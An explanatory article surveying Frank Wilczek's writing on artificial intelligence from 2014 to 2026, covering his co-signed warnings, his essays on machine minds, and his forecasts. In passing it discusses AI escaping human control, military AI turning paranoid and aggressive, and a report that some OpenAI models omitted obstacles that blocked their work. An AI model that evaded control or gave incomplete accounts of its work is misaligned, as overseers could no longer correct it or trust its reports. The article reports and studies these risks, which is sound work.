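# Frank Wilczek's views on artificial intelligence, 2014 to 2026

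## What did Wilczek warn of in 2014 and 2015?

Frank Wilczek (born 1951) is an American theoretical physicist and professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He shared the 2004 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on the strong nuclear force, which binds quarks together inside protons and neutrons. At 21, as a graduate student at Princeton, he did the central part of that work with David Gross. His later work includes the theory of axions, hypothetical particles that may make up dark matter.

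Since 2014, Wilczek has written and spoken about artificial intelligence (AI) for a general audience. That year he co-signed a well-known warning about advanced AI. In later essays and columns he treated machine minds as natural and welcome. In October 2025 he signed a call to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks.

Several of these statements are connected to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI and other technologies. The MIT physicist Max Tegmark founded it in 2014 with four others, including the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and still chairs it.

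Wilczek's own role at FLI goes back to its launch on 24 May 2014. The Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford, called him one of FLI's "board members" in its notice of the event, together with Tallinn, the geneticist George Church and the actor Alan Alda. In his case this probably meant the scientific advisory board, where Wikipedia's *Future of Life Institute* still placed him in March 2022. FLI's profile page, *Frank Wilczek*, covers his physics but gives no adviser's title or starting date, and FLI's *Our people* listed only directors and staff in November 2026. It is unclear whether he still advises FLI.

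### The article with Hawking, Russell and Tegmark

Wilczek's co-authors in 2014 were Tegmark, the Cambridge physicist Stephen Hawking, and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote a leading AI textbook. Hawking, Tegmark and colleagues (2014) first published their short article in The Huffington Post. By 22 April, bloggers were copying passages from it, including Wei in *We should take Skynet seriously*. The British newspaper The Independent reprinted it on 1 May, listing the authors alphabetically as Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek.

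The wording barely changed between the two printings. In the comparison with aliens, for example, the aliens send "a text message" in the first and "a message" in the second. The headline of the Independent's *Stephen Hawking* matters more, because it opens with Hawking's name and a quotation about a film, and the line beneath mentions only "a group of leading scientists". Anyone who read no further would have thought the warning was Hawking's alone.

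The film was *Transcendence*, a Hollywood story about superhuman machine intelligence. The authors worried that people would dismiss the idea as science fiction, and thought this might be humanity's worst mistake. They saw self-driving cars, a computer's victory in the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and voice assistants such as Siri as early symptoms of an arms race in information technology, and thought these would probably seem minor compared with what the coming decades would bring. They reasoned that everything civilisation has to offer comes from human intelligence, so tools that magnify intelligence might help to end war, disease and poverty. In their view, success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history, but might also be the last "unless we learn how to avoid the risks".

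They sorted those risks by how far off they were. The nearest risk was autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision each time. Armed forces were already considering these weapons, and the authors noted that the United Nations and Human Rights Watch had advocated a treaty to ban them. No such treaty exists twelve years later. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that a conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to hold two more years of discussion, but no commitment to binding rules. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, attributed this to Russia's refusal to accept the word "negotiate".

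Wilczek and his co-authors saw an economic risk in the medium term. Drawing on *The Second Machine Age*, by Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, they expected AI to bring "both great wealth and great dislocation". They gave the subject one sentence and did not estimate how many jobs would be lost or who would lose them.

They gave more space to the long term. They argued that no physical law prevents particles from being arranged to compute better than a human brain does. The mathematician Irving Good had realised in 1965 that machines with superhuman intelligence could keep improving their own design, since a better machine would also be a better designer of machines. The writer Vernor Vinge later used the word "singularity" for the supposed point at which this happens so fast that machines leave human intelligence far behind. Wilczek and his co-authors wrote that one could imagine such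 AI outsmarting financial markets, inventing faster than human researchers, manipulating political leaders and building weapons no human understands. They concluded that the effect of AI depends in the short term on who controls it and in the long term on whether anyone can control it.

Some of these steps are much stronger than others. Anyone who thinks the brain is a physical object will find the claim about physics hard to dispute, but it only removes an objection to such machines and gives no reason to expect them soon, or at all. Wilczek and his co-authors were careful about self-improvement, calling an explosive transition "possible" and allowing that it might look quite different from the one in the film. The step to loss of control is the weakest. They listed what a superhuman machine might be able to do, but did not explain why it would do those things against its makers' wishes,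 or why its makers could not prevent it.

They also did not offer a date or a probability. The closest they came to a date was in a comparison with a superior alien civilisation that sends word it will arrive in a few decades. They wrote that humanity would hardly reply that it would leave the lights on and then do nothing, yet this was more or less what was happening with AI.

The alien image illustrates complacency well, but it fits AI development poorly in another respect, because the aliens are coming whatever anyone on Earth does, while people could in principle decline to build AI. Wilczek and his co-authors did not discuss that possibility. They complained that "little serious research" on these questions went on outside a handful of non-profit institutes, and they ended by inviting everyone to ask what could be done now to improve the odds. The philosophy faculty at the University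 of Cambridge (2014) accurately described the article as a call for more research. The only prohibition Wilczek and his co-authors mentioned was the weapons treaty, which they reported as other people's proposal.

They also had some stake in the request, because "more research" meant in part more support for organisations they helped to run or advise. The four institutes they named included FLI, which officially launched a month later, and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which had Hawking, Russell and Tegmark on its advisory board. The biographical notes in The Independent omit these connections. This does not make the complaint false, since people who worry about a neglected problem are the most likely to found or join an institute for it.

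### How much of it was Wilczek's?

A joint article is good evidence of what each author was willing to defend in public. Wilczek knowingly put his name to the claim that AI might end human history, in an article that millions of people could read. But it is unclear from the article who drafted which sentence, what anyone conceded to the others, or whether all four cared equally about weapons, jobs and machines escaping human control. Tegmark may well have led the effort, since Scientific American traced the public warnings of Hawking, Bill Gates and Elon Musk in this period to an initiative of his.

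Each panellist at FLI's launch a few weeks later had a subject. Tegmark (2014), in *FLI launch event @ MIT*, recorded Wilczek's as "near-term AI and autonomous weapons", while Tallinn had long-term AI and the singularity. This suggests where Wilczek's own emphasis lay, but the organisers may simply have assigned the topics, so it would be weak evidence on its own.

In January 2015 Wilczek signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute (FLI). It followed a conference in Puerto Rico which, according to FLI's *Our history*, brought AI developers together with experts in economics, law and ethics to find research directions that would secure the benefits of AI and avoid the pitfalls. The Register's *Hawking and friends* (2015) counted more than 150 signatories and singled out Hawking, Musk and Wilczek. Like the previous year's article, the letter did not demand a stop to AI research,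 and Gizmodo's *Prominent Scientists Sign Letter of Warning About AI Risks* stressed that the signatories did not want a ban. A signature among more than 150 is even weaker evidence of one person's reasoning than a byline among four, so Wilczek's reasoning has to be sought in what he wrote by himself.

### Incentives and military machines

For its annual question in 2015, the website Edge asked a large group of scientists and writers what they thought about machines that think. Wilczek (2015) replied with *Three Observations on Artificial Intelligence*, which is less than a page and a half long. His first observation, that all intelligence is machine intelligence, is about what minds are. He explained his fears in the other two, which are about the goals AI will have.

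In 2015 Wilczek wrote that AI is "not the product of an alien invasion" but an artefact of a particular human culture, whose values it reflects. This reads almost like a correction of his comparison to a message from aliens less than a year before, though he did not mention the earlier article. The two are compatible, since the 2014 comparison was about how badly humanity was preparing and the 2015 remark is about where AI comes from. But aliens would have purposes of their own, which humans could only guess at. If AI takes its values from the people who make it, a worried reader has reason to examine those people and what they are asking for.

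Wilczek did not find this reassuring. He drew on David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, who held that reason is and ought to be "the slave of the passions". By passions Hume meant, roughly, all motives that do not themselves come from reasoning. Reason can work out how to get something but cannot by itself make anyone want it. Wilczek thought this was as true of machines as of people: "Incentives, not abstract logic, drive behavior." On this view, making a machine cleverer does not in itself make it kinder or crueller, because how it acts depends on the goals its makers have given it.

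This gives a reason why a capable machine might do harm, which the 2014 article did not. It also explains why Wilczek found military AI the most alarming kind. Designers would want an artificial soldier or an armed drone to be alert to threats and skilled at fighting them. He argued that if these traits, which are virtues in a soldier, go even slightly wrong, they turn into paranoia and aggression, and researchers could find that they had helped to create "armies of powerful, clever, vicious paranoiacs".

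Wilczek gave no worked example, but a simple one shows how little has to go wrong. Suppose a machine guard must decide whether to fire at an approaching object, which is hostile with probability *p*. Its designers have set a penalty *M* for missing an attack and a penalty *F* for shooting at something harmless. The average penalty is *pM* for holding fire and (1 − *p*)*F* for firing, so the guard does best to fire whenever *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). If the designers set *M* at 99 times *F*, which may seem prudent to people who fear a surprise attack, the guard will fire at anything with more than a 1 per cent chance of being hostile. Its reasoning is sound, and making it more intelligent would improve its estimate of *p* without changing the threshold.

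Designers can raise *F*, and they have good reasons to, because a weapon that fires at false threats will sooner or later shoot its own side or start a war that no government wanted. Armies put great effort into discipline for this reason, a point Wilczek did not discuss. But his other remarks suggest why restraint might still fail. Armed forces, he said, are rich, spend a great deal on AI research, and feel they have to keep up with one another. A commander who expects the enemy's machines to shoot early has a motive to let his own shoot earlier. Wilczek added in a parenthesis that militaries "anticipate possible threats and prepare to combat them", which is the same disposition he feared in the machines. The builders may therefore be poorly placed to notice when that disposition has gone too far.

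Wilczek presented this as his judgement and gave no date or probability. He acknowledged that incentives could go wrong in many ways, but thought the military route the most plausible. It requires only machines that are clever, well armed and badly motivated, not superintelligence or a singularity. It also doesn't fit the scheme of the 2014 article, which placed autonomous weapons in the near term, where the concern was who would control them. In the 2015 essay, the makers of such weapons may lose control of them without any rival taking it.

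The only remedy Wilczek offers in the online essay is "careful restraint and tact" from researchers. The printed version, in the anthology *What to Think About Machines That Think*, may contain more. According to Unearned Wisdom's *Book Summaries*, a machine-made digest, he also called for transparency and open discussion, and wanted AI researchers to pledge to abstain from secret research. Such a pledge would fit his argument, since secrecy gives rival militaries more reason for suspicion. But a digest of this kind is weak evidence of what he wrote, and the pledge remains unconfirmed.

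## Why does he think machines can have minds like ours?

Wilczek's case for machine minds starts from the Astonishing Hypothesis, the biologist Francis Crick's name for the claim that the mind is wholly a product of nerve cells and their molecules. In the first of his 2015 observations for Edge, Wilczek wrote that the hypothesis looked "inescapable", since neuroscientists had met no boundary and computers were reproducing more and more of the behaviour that people call intelligent in humans. If Crick was right, he reasoned, then "all intelligence is machine intelligence", and natural and artificial intelligence differ only in how they are made.

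Wilczek admitted that brains and most computers work very differently. Brains use huge numbers of noisy analogue neurons at the same time, while most computers use much faster digital parts that work one step at a time. But he saw the difference shrinking as engineers built neural networks in silicon and people came to rely on digital devices. He already felt that his laptop was an extension of himself.

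Wilczek made the full argument four years later in *The Unity of Intelligence*, an essay for the anthology *Possible Minds*. Brockman (2019), the anthology's editor, introduced the essay in the manuscript, *Deep Thinking*, by repeating the three observations from 2015, so he evidently saw the two pieces as connected. Wilczek asked whether an artificial intelligence can be conscious, whether it can be creative and whether it can be evil. He answered yes to all three, and thought the evidence from neuroscience and physics would make a "no" to any of them "very surprising".

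### The four steps

He summarised his reasoning in four lines, which come to this:

1. The human mind emerges from matter.
2. Matter is what physics describes it to be.
3. So the human mind emerges from physical processes that people understand and can reproduce artificially.
4. So natural intelligence is "a special case of artificial intelligence".

Morris, in *Frank Wilczek’s simple answer to three contentious questions about AI*, quotes nearly identical lines from the published book. Wilczek called the conclusion "the astonishing corollary", after Crick, and used it to answer the three questions. He reasoned that humans are obviously conscious, creative and capable of evil, so an artificial intelligence could be too. This is a claim about what is possible, and it doesn't establish whether a particular machine has any of these features.

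Wilczek first pointed out that neuroscientists explain thought and behaviour through electrical and chemical signals, and have never needed a consciousness that acts separately from the brain. He added that physicists who study very delicate effects shield their equipment from stray magnetic fields and correct for passing cars and tiny earthquakes, but have never had to correct for what people nearby are thinking. "Thought waves" that push matter around therefore do not seem to exist.

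The argument from physics is weaker than it looks, because a detector sensitive enough to pick up a mind that acts at a distance might still miss one that acts only on the neurons of its own brain. Wilczek's case therefore depends mostly on the neuroscience.

The second line is hard to fault. In *Ecology of Intelligence*, a talk that Edge published in July 2019, Wilczek (2019) noted that physicists have tested the basic laws in far more extreme conditions than those inside a brain, where everything is "mild". The line would fail only if some large physical effect in ordinary matter at body temperature had escaped investigators for decades. But when Plasencia asked him about free will in *‘Physicists Have Always Been Philosophers’*, he replied that "we don't really know for sure" whether physics as we understand it is enough, though he thought scientists had a very good hypothesis.

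The third line is ambiguous, because people can understand the laws that govern a thing without understanding the thing itself. Ganguli (2026) writes in *Daedalus* that scientists have precise laws for space, time, matter and energy, but "are only beginning to understand our mental reality". Wilczek himself cited the physicist Philip Anderson's essay "More Is Different", which argues that nobody can simply extrapolate the behaviour of large aggregates from that of a few particles. He cited it to show that simple parts can do remarkable things together, and gave superconductors, lasers and a phone that wins at chess as examples. But engineers designed the phone and can trace how it works, which nobody can yet do for a brain.

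Someone could make a perfect copy of a brain without that kind of understanding, by reproducing every part without knowing what it was for. Wilczek did not expect anyone to do so. After the 2019 talk, John Brockman, the anthology's editor, asked him about replicating a brain. Wilczek said that he meant replicating its function, and that this was "very much a thought experiment" and "not practical at all". Neil Gershenfeld, who directs a research centre at MIT, objected that researchers were already slicing mouse brains and using electron microscopes with 100 beams to map every synapse, the junction where one neuron signals to another. Wilczek answered that this was still very far from a functioning brain, or even a functioning piece of one.

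If Wilczek is right, some possible machine would have a mind like a human's. But engineers do not build today's AI systems by copying brains neuron by neuron, and a program that works in some other way might or might not have such a mind.

### Would a copy have experiences?

Wilczek accepted that his first two lines were hypotheses and might be false, though only if someone made a "foundation-shattering discovery". He treated the rest as straightforward deduction. The main philosophical objections are to the deduction and require no new physics.

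In the essay, Wilczek imagined that engineers "duplicate, or accurately simulate" the processes in a brain and connect the result to sense organs and muscles. The trouble starts when he assumes that duplication and accurate simulation are equivalent.

Even leaving consciousness aside, the claim that a computer could simulate a brain assumes that computers can in principle work out the consequences of physical laws closely enough. This assumption is not one of Wilczek's four lines, although many physicists would probably grant it. Bender (2026) criticises the 1955 research proposal that gave artificial intelligence its name for resting on an "unfounded assumption" that learning and intelligence are computable. Wilczek's premises give that assumption some support: if physical laws determine what a brain does, a computer that could work out their consequences closely enough could predict what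 the brain would do.

The American philosopher John Searle argued that running a program can never be enough for understanding, even if the program is a perfect simulation. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagined himself locked in a room with Chinese symbols, which he cannot read, and an English rulebook for matching them by shape. People outside pass in stories and questions in Chinese. He follows the rules and passes symbols back, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he does not understand a word. Searle reasoned that a computer running the same program would only be doing what he does, so it would not understand the Chinese either.

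Searle thought that brains are machines, so he accepted that machines can think, and he was not arguing for a soul. Of artificial machines he wrote, "If you can exactly duplicate the causes, you could duplicate the effects." He even allowed that some other chemistry might produce a mind. He would therefore have accepted Wilczek's thought experiment if it used the word "duplicate", but not if it used "simulate".

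Searle also considered a program that copies the firing of every synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. He imagined a man operating a huge system of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse, and opening and closing valves until the right answer comes out. He thought it absurd to suppose that the man, the pipes or the two together understand Chinese. In his view, the pipes reproduce the pattern of firings but not the brain's power to cause thought.

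Functionalists disagree. They hold that what makes something a mental state is what causes it and what it causes, whatever it is made of. On their view, the man in the room is only one part of a larger system, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle replied that he could memorise the rulebook and do everything in his head. He would then be the whole system, and he would still understand no Chinese.

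This reply relies heavily on intuition about a case that nobody can properly imagine. If a brain has a hundred trillion synapses, each active about once a second, a man turning one valve a second would need around three million years to reproduce a single second of thought. Our intuitions about what such a system could understand may not be very reliable.

Searle also argued that functionalists would have to admit that stomachs understand things, since a stomach processes information on some descriptions. He took this to be absurd. Wilczek was comfortable with this sort of conclusion, and suggested in 2019 that natural intelligence might exist "even in our digestive system and immune system". The disagreement is partly about words, because Wilczek was talking about intelligence, which can be judged by what a system manages to do, and Searle was talking about understanding. Blaise Agüera y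 Arcas, a vice-president at Google, defends a view of intelligence close to Wilczek's. According to MIT's Poggio Lab, he regards intelligence as a kind of prediction that does not depend on what the system is made of, and thinks large language models really have it. This view leaves open whether such models have conscious experience.

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, gives a different reason for doubt. Tononi identifies consciousness with Φ (phi), a measure of how much the parts of a system affect one another as a whole, beyond what they would do separately. Φ depends on the physical connections in the hardware rather than on the program. In an ordinary computer each transistor directly affects only a few others, so Φ stays very low even if the machine is running a perfect simulation of a brain. According to the theory, the simulation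 would talk exactly like a conscious person but experience almost nothing. A chip whose physical wiring reproduced the brain's feedback loops could have a much higher Φ. The theory is controversial, and in 2023 more than a hundred researchers signed a letter calling it pseudoscience. But one of its best-known supporters is Christof Koch, who worked for years with Crick on the biology of consciousness, so people can believe that the brain produces the mind without sharing Wilczek's view of computers.

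The philosopher David Chalmers, who took part in the discussion after Wilczek's talk, has given a well-known functionalist answer to doubts like these. He imagines surgeons replacing a patient's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every signal just as the neurons did. Her behaviour does not change, and she goes on describing bright colours and sharp pains. If her experience were fading during the operation, she would be badly wrong about her own mind while reasoning well about everything else. Chalmers finds this very hard to believe, and concludes that her experience would remain. The argument is good but not a proof, because she would give the same reports even if her experience had faded.

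Wilczek did not discuss these debates in the essay. He wrote that if engineers reproduced a brain, "Nothing observable would be missing", and that he would have "no less (and no more) reason" to call the result conscious than to call other people conscious. This seems right for an exact physical duplicate, but it is doubtful for a program on an ordinary computer, because behaviour is not people's only evidence about each other. They also know that other people have the same kind of brain. Searle agreed that it would be "irresistible" to credit a perfectly humanlike robot with a mind, but only as long as one knew nothing about what was inside it.

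The word "observable" also leaves out consciousness, which is the point in dispute. In 2015 Wilczek wrote of "consciousness, also known as Mind", as though the two were the same. After the 2019 talk, the novelist Ian McEwan asked about the chances of making a self-conscious machine. Wilczek answered that most physicists regard consciousness as an epiphenomenon and that, "with all apologies", he did not think of it as a central problem.

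Philosophers use "epiphenomenon" to mean a by-product that has no effects of its own. If consciousness is like that, no experiment on a machine's behaviour could detect it, and the lack of thought waves in physics laboratories is no evidence about it either. If Wilczek meant the word in this strict sense, his remark undermines his essay, because it leaves him no observational basis for his first "yes". But he may have meant only that consciousness arises from simpler processes, which is how many physicists would loosely use the word, and then the problem disappears.

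His answer on creativity is the easiest of the three to defend, because a proof that nobody has thought of before is new whether or not the machine that produced it enjoyed finding it. His answer on evil is harder to assess, because anyone who thinks evil requires conscious intention must first decide whether machines can be conscious. But a machine with harmful goals could do as much damage without any inner life, so his 2015 fear of military AI didn't depend on machines being conscious.

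### Is natural intelligence a "special case" of artificial intelligence?

Even if all of these objections fail, the fourth line goes further than the first three support. If human minds are physical, and engineers can build physical systems that do the same things, then both kinds of intelligence are physical. But human intelligence would be a special case of artificial intelligence only if human brains were artefacts, and they are not.

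The conclusion does follow if "artificial intelligence" means any kind of intelligence that engineers could in principle build, whether or not anyone ever does. Human intelligence is then one of many kinds. But read this way, the conclusion does little more than restate the third line in more striking words. Wilczek put it better in 2015, when he wrote that natural and artificial intelligence differ in how they are made. By that definition, natural intelligence can't be a kind of artificial intelligence, although the two may be alike in every other way.

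Wilczek believed that the human mind is only one of many possible kinds. In a 2019 talk, he objected to people speaking of AI "as if it's one thing", because artificial soldiers and servants would have very different minds. Caroline Jones, an art historian at MIT, asked him whether a machine would need a body like ours. He thought it would need some way of sensing the world, but that the number of eyes and the material of the skin were "very negotiable". He made an exception for machines meant to keep people company or understand human experience, which might have to imitate humans quite closely.

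### How do machines and brains compare?

Physics permits machine minds, on Wilczek's account, but it does not make them equal to human ones. His 2019 talk and the essay compare the two as pieces of engineering:

| | Machines | Brains |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | About 10 billion operations a second for a transistor | About 40 separate images a second |
| Errors | Digital storage allows exact correction | Analogue memories can erode |
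| Copying | Can load large amounts of information automatically | Learn mostly by interacting with the world |
| New senses | Can accept an ultraviolet camera as a plug-in part | Closed structure, and the body resists implants |
| Upkeep | No need for rest, and no death | Need food and sleep, and die |
| Layout | Chips are basically flat | Compact, using all three dimensions |
| Damage | Faults often force a restart | Can repair or work around many injuries |
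| Connections per unit | Perhaps a hundred | Thousands |
| Growth | Factories make chips in clean rooms | Cells multiply by reproducing themselves |

He also thought machines could add quantum processors as modules, which would be very difficult to connect to a warm, wet brain. Evolution has fitted human eyes, ears and hands to the world, but Wilczek did not expect them to be hard for machines to match. Cameras can already do better than human vision, which covers a small part of the spectrum, reduces it to three crude averages and cannot detect polarisation.

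The figures for speed do not support what he said about them. Dividing 10 billion operations by 40 images gives

10,000,000,000 ÷ 40 = 250,000,000,

or a quarter of a billion. Wilczek told his audience that there was "a factor of a billion there, at least", and then added another order of magnitude. In the essay he was more careful and wrote "close to a billion", using the time between a neuron's impulses, which he put at a few tens per second. The 10 billion is also generous. Another contributor to the anthology, in a passage that epstein-data reproduces, wrote that clock speeds had "maxed out at a few gigahertz", and at 4 gigahertz the ratio would fall to 100 million.

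A bigger problem is that one number is the speed of a single switch, while the other is the speed at which a whole visual system takes in pictures. Suppose recognising one picture takes 4 billion operations, about what a standard image-recognition program of the mid-2010s needed. A single circuit performing 10 billion operations a second would then recognise two or three pictures a second, far fewer than 40. Real computers are much faster than this because they run many circuits at once, as brains do. Electronic parts are far faster than neurons, but this does not make a computer a hundred million times faster at seeing or thinking.

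His comparison of connections has a similar weakness. In the talk, he gave neurons thousands of connections and computer units perhaps a hundred; in the essay, he gave neurons "several hundred" and computer units "only a handful." Both versions compare neurons with pieces of hardware. But the connections in an artificial neural network are numbers in a program, and one artificial neuron can take input from thousands of others even if each transistor connects to very few. The computer works through these connections in rapid succession, so it uses some of its speed to make up for its sparse wiring.

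Wilczek thought the brain's most profound advantages were its connections and its growth, and that the two worked together. Repeated cell division gives a young brain an enormous number of cells and connections, and experience then strengthens the useful connections and removes many of the others. He knew that artificial networks already learned somewhat similarly, by adjusting their connections in response to feedback, and he called this "very powerful". But he saw nothing in engineering like the exponential growth of sophisticated, self-reproducing units. This was a large part of why he expected machines to take decades, if not centuries, to overtake people.

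## Does he expect machines to overtake or replace humans, and when?

Wilczek expects machines to overtake human intelligence eventually, but in 2019 he thought this was a long way off. In his Edge talk that July, he said, "I don't think a singularity is imminent," because "the engineering substrate just isn't there". Engineers had nothing like the brain's dense connections or its growth from cells that copy themselves.

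He then said that anyone waiting for quantum computers to create a singularity was "misguided", and added, "That crossover, fortunately, will take decades, if not centuries." "That crossover" may mean either the quantum singularity or the point at which AI overtakes people, which he had mentioned two sentences earlier.

The second reading seems more likely, because a crossover is normally a point where one thing overtakes another. It also fits the discussion afterwards, when the physicist Seth Lloyd asked whether Wilczek's main point was that "this is going to happen, but it's going to happen slowly", and Wilczek said yes. But Lloyd did not ask how slowly, so Wilczek may have meant the centuries to apply only to quantum machines.

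According to Science News' *Nobel laureate foresees mind-expanding future of physics*, Wilczek forecast that large quantum computers would lead to "quantum artificial intelligence", which could explore very different scenarios in parallel. But he did not expect this to provide a short cut.

In Edge's *Communal Intelligence*, another speaker agreed with Wilczek that no singularity was near, and complained that many Silicon Valley billionaires seemed to expect to upload themselves into a computer soon.

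Wilczek thought demand would keep pushing machine intelligence upwards, because consumers want machine servants, better-equipped children and an edge over other people, and armed forces want artificial soldiers. Artificial soldiers worried him for the reasons he had given in 2015. He also thought it "inevitable" that cyborgs or machines would lead the exploration of space, because human bodies need water and supplies and tolerate radiation badly.

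### Why did he think slowness was fortunate?

Wilczek expected an "ecology of intelligence", a long period in which humans, enhanced humans and many kinds of machine intelligence coexist. He thought smartphones had already enhanced people in fairly trivial ways, and that the connection between people and their devices would become more intimate. People who used such devices from childhood would be "cyborgs from the very beginning" and would think differently from the adults of 2019. He expected independent machines and intelligent networks to develop alongside them.

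He thought this period would last decades, which is very short for biological evolution but a reasonable time for political and economic institutions to adapt. He called the delay fortunate because it would also give people and machines time to develop a shared morality.

Wilczek thought it "very misguided" to suppose that anyone could program morality. People walk, learn languages and construct a three-dimensional world from the partial information in their retinas, but they don't know how they do these things, so they can't write down the rules for a machine. He thought they understood even less about how they learn morality, or what it is. In his view, people learn it by dealing with the world and with other people, and machines would have to learn it in much the same way.

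Wilczek took an exchange about self-driving cars as an example of the danger of trying to solve complicated problems without practical experience. The political scientist Robert Axelrod said that autonomous vehicles were already ten times better than human drivers, then lowered the figure to "at least 1.2 times" when challenged. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied that even this was misleading, because the cars drove under very different conditions from people, and things changed dramatically once human drivers and pedestrians were involved.

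The argument is partly persuasive. Nobody has written a complete set of moral rules, and companies now shape the behaviour of AI models largely by training them on examples and feedback, which is closer to Wilczek's picture than to a list of commands. But machines can also learn bad behaviour from experience. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than their predecessor, but in two tests more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work. A machine that learns its morality on a battlefield might learn much worse behaviour than this kind of omission.

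Learning by trial and error also works best when the errors are small enough to correct. Children learn morality while they are weaker than the adults around them, who can stop them from doing much damage. If a machine became more capable than its teachers before it had finished learning, they might not be able to stop it. Wilczek's slow timetable, if correct, would avoid this problem.

He also rejected talk of AI as "us versus them", because machines are "our creations" and will be "part of society". This is a fair objection to treating all AI as a single foreign power, but it doesn't show that people and their machines will get along. An ecology can include predators and species that drive others out, and the vicious artificial armies he feared in 2015 would also be human creations.

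### Do his columns treat machines as humanity's successors?

Wilczek wrote a regular column for The Wall Street Journal from 2015 to 2023. His *Publications in the Wall Street Journal* lists 81 pieces, most with titles about physics. Five columns might bear on whether machines will replace people, merge with them or live beside them.

Two of these columns, "Offloading will liberate our minds" (February 2017) and "We Are All Cyborgs" (October 2021), have titles that suggest humans merging with machines. The titles fit his 2015 remark that his laptop was an extension of himself. But titles are weak evidence of what the columns argue, and there is no stronger evidence that these two are about merger.

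In February 2018 Wilczek published "Intelligent life elsewhere? Maybe it's hiding", about the physicist Enrico Fermi's question of why nobody has seen other technological civilisations if they are common in the galaxy. Centauri Dreams' *Computation Between the Stars* (2018) quotes Wilczek's view that "plenty of older technological civilizations are out there". He suggested that the most advanced ones might be hard to see because they are small.

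His reasoning starts from the speed of light, which limits how quickly the parts of a mind can exchange information. Light travels about 300 million metres a second, and a computer running at 10 gigahertz takes 10 billion steps a second. In one step, light therefore covers

300,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000,000 = 0.03 metres,

or 3 centimetres, just over an inch. If two parts of the machine are a metre apart, a message between them takes about 33 steps to arrive, and a reply takes as long again. Wilczek concluded that thinkers who wanted to be both "quick-witted and coherent" would keep their technology small. He also thought that quantum computing works best where it is cold and dark, which would give such minds a reason to live far from stars.

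The calculation is right, but it limits only minds whose parts need up-to-date information from one another at every step. A large system can still do a lot if its parts work separately for a while and then compare results, as the chips in a data centre do. A small mind can also have large effects. One reader of Centauri Dreams pointed out that a compact brain can have a large body, and that a cloud of tiny thinking machines would still give off heat.

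Nicholas Carr, who writes about technology and culture, drew a more cheerful conclusion in Rough Type's *AI*. He called the idea "the Ziggy Stardust Syndrome", after the David Bowie character who was "sucked up into his mind", and wrote that once the singularity happens, AI "implodes into invisibility". He had never liked the notion of a superintelligence set on conquest, which seemed to him to assume an AI would act like a human. He found it strangely hopeful that the ultimate intelligence might be "the ultimate introvert".

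The singularity is Carr's addition, and he is more confident than Wilczek, who wrote only that such a civilisation "might just want to be left alone". It is also unclear why an introverted machine would be safe to live near, since it would still need energy and materials that people might be using. Another reader of Centauri Dreams objected that even if nearly every individual in a civilisation preferred to stay small and quiet, a single one could start spreading across the galaxy.

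None of this shows what will happen to humanity. The speed of light limits the size of a fast mind whether its builders still live alongside it or died out long before. Centauri Dreams asked whether AI might soon succeed a culture like ours, but described this as an issue "unstated in Wilczek's article". The column at most hints at an answer. If Wilczek thinks advanced civilisations tend to become machine civilisations, he may expect the same of ours.

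Wilczek's January 2020 column, reprinted by MIT Physics as *Are We Living in a Simulated World?*, offers even less support for the idea that machines will replace humans. In it he argued that people probably do not live in a simulation, partly because the properties of a proton are extremely hard to calculate, which would make protons a poor building material for a simulated world. He mentioned that "many experts" expect self-aware artificial minds to be possible one day. Such minds might live in programmed worlds and know nothing of physical reality, so they would be unlikely to take it over.

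"The Road to Self-Reproducing Machines", from September 2021, matters more for his forecast because it covers the kind of engineering he had found missing two years earlier. Wilczek described a design that the mathematician John von Neumann left unfinished when he died in 1957. Von Neumann's "universal replicator" has three parts. Machine A gathers resources and builds whatever a program specifies. Program B contains the instructions for some useful product. Program C contains the instructions for making another A, B and C, so that each copy can make further copies.

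Wilczek thought that engineers could in principle build something similar from a 3D printer and a computer, and that molecular machines built from plans in DNA would make the idea more practical. He was attracted by the exponential growth this would allow. If each machine copied itself once a month and none broke down, one machine would become more than a billion in 30 months. He thought such growth might make it possible to transform other planets, and that the machines would "blur the distinction between life and non-life".

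Of the columns whose arguments are clear, this one comes closest to describing how machines could replace people, though he did not predict that they would or discuss the danger that they might. He wrote that it would not be hard to add variation to the copies, on purpose or through "loose quality control". Machines that copy themselves with variations will evolve by natural selection, which favours whichever make the most copies, whether or not they are still useful to anyone.

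None of these columns is known to predict replacement. His clearest statement about successors predates them and the 2014 warning. In *A New Perspective on the Future of Human Evolution*, Wilczek (2006) compared present-day humans to archaeopteryx, the early bird that could fly, "but not very well". He called humanity "a transitional stage" and predicted that within a century "the most capable information processors will not be human brains". He thought the brain's advantages would fade as engineers learned to build in three dimensions and to make machines that assemble themselves and tolerate faults.

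Even there, he described several kinds of successor. Parents would choose their children's genes, and people would add more devices to the watches and mobile phones that had already made them "man-machine hybrids". For space travel, he thought designers would probably create new species with a large non-biological part. He wrote of "our evolutionary successors", but did not say they would displace humans.

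Wilczek returned to the image of archaeopteryx in 2019, ending *The Unity of Intelligence* with the superhuman hero of Olaf Stapledon's novel *Odd John*, who fondly calls Homo sapiens the archaeopteryx of the spirit. He seems to have believed throughout that something greater than present-day humans would come, and to have been fairly relaxed about it, partly because he expected it to come slowly.

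### How does the forecast look in late 2026?

Wilczek's premise about hardware has held up worst. He was right that engineers lacked chips that grow, repair themselves and make copies of themselves, and engineers still lack them. But AI has improved enormously without them, as companies have bought vast numbers of ordinary chips. *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (Fortune, October 2026) reported that Amazon alone planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year. Factories and money have achieved some of what Wilczek thought would require something like biological growth.

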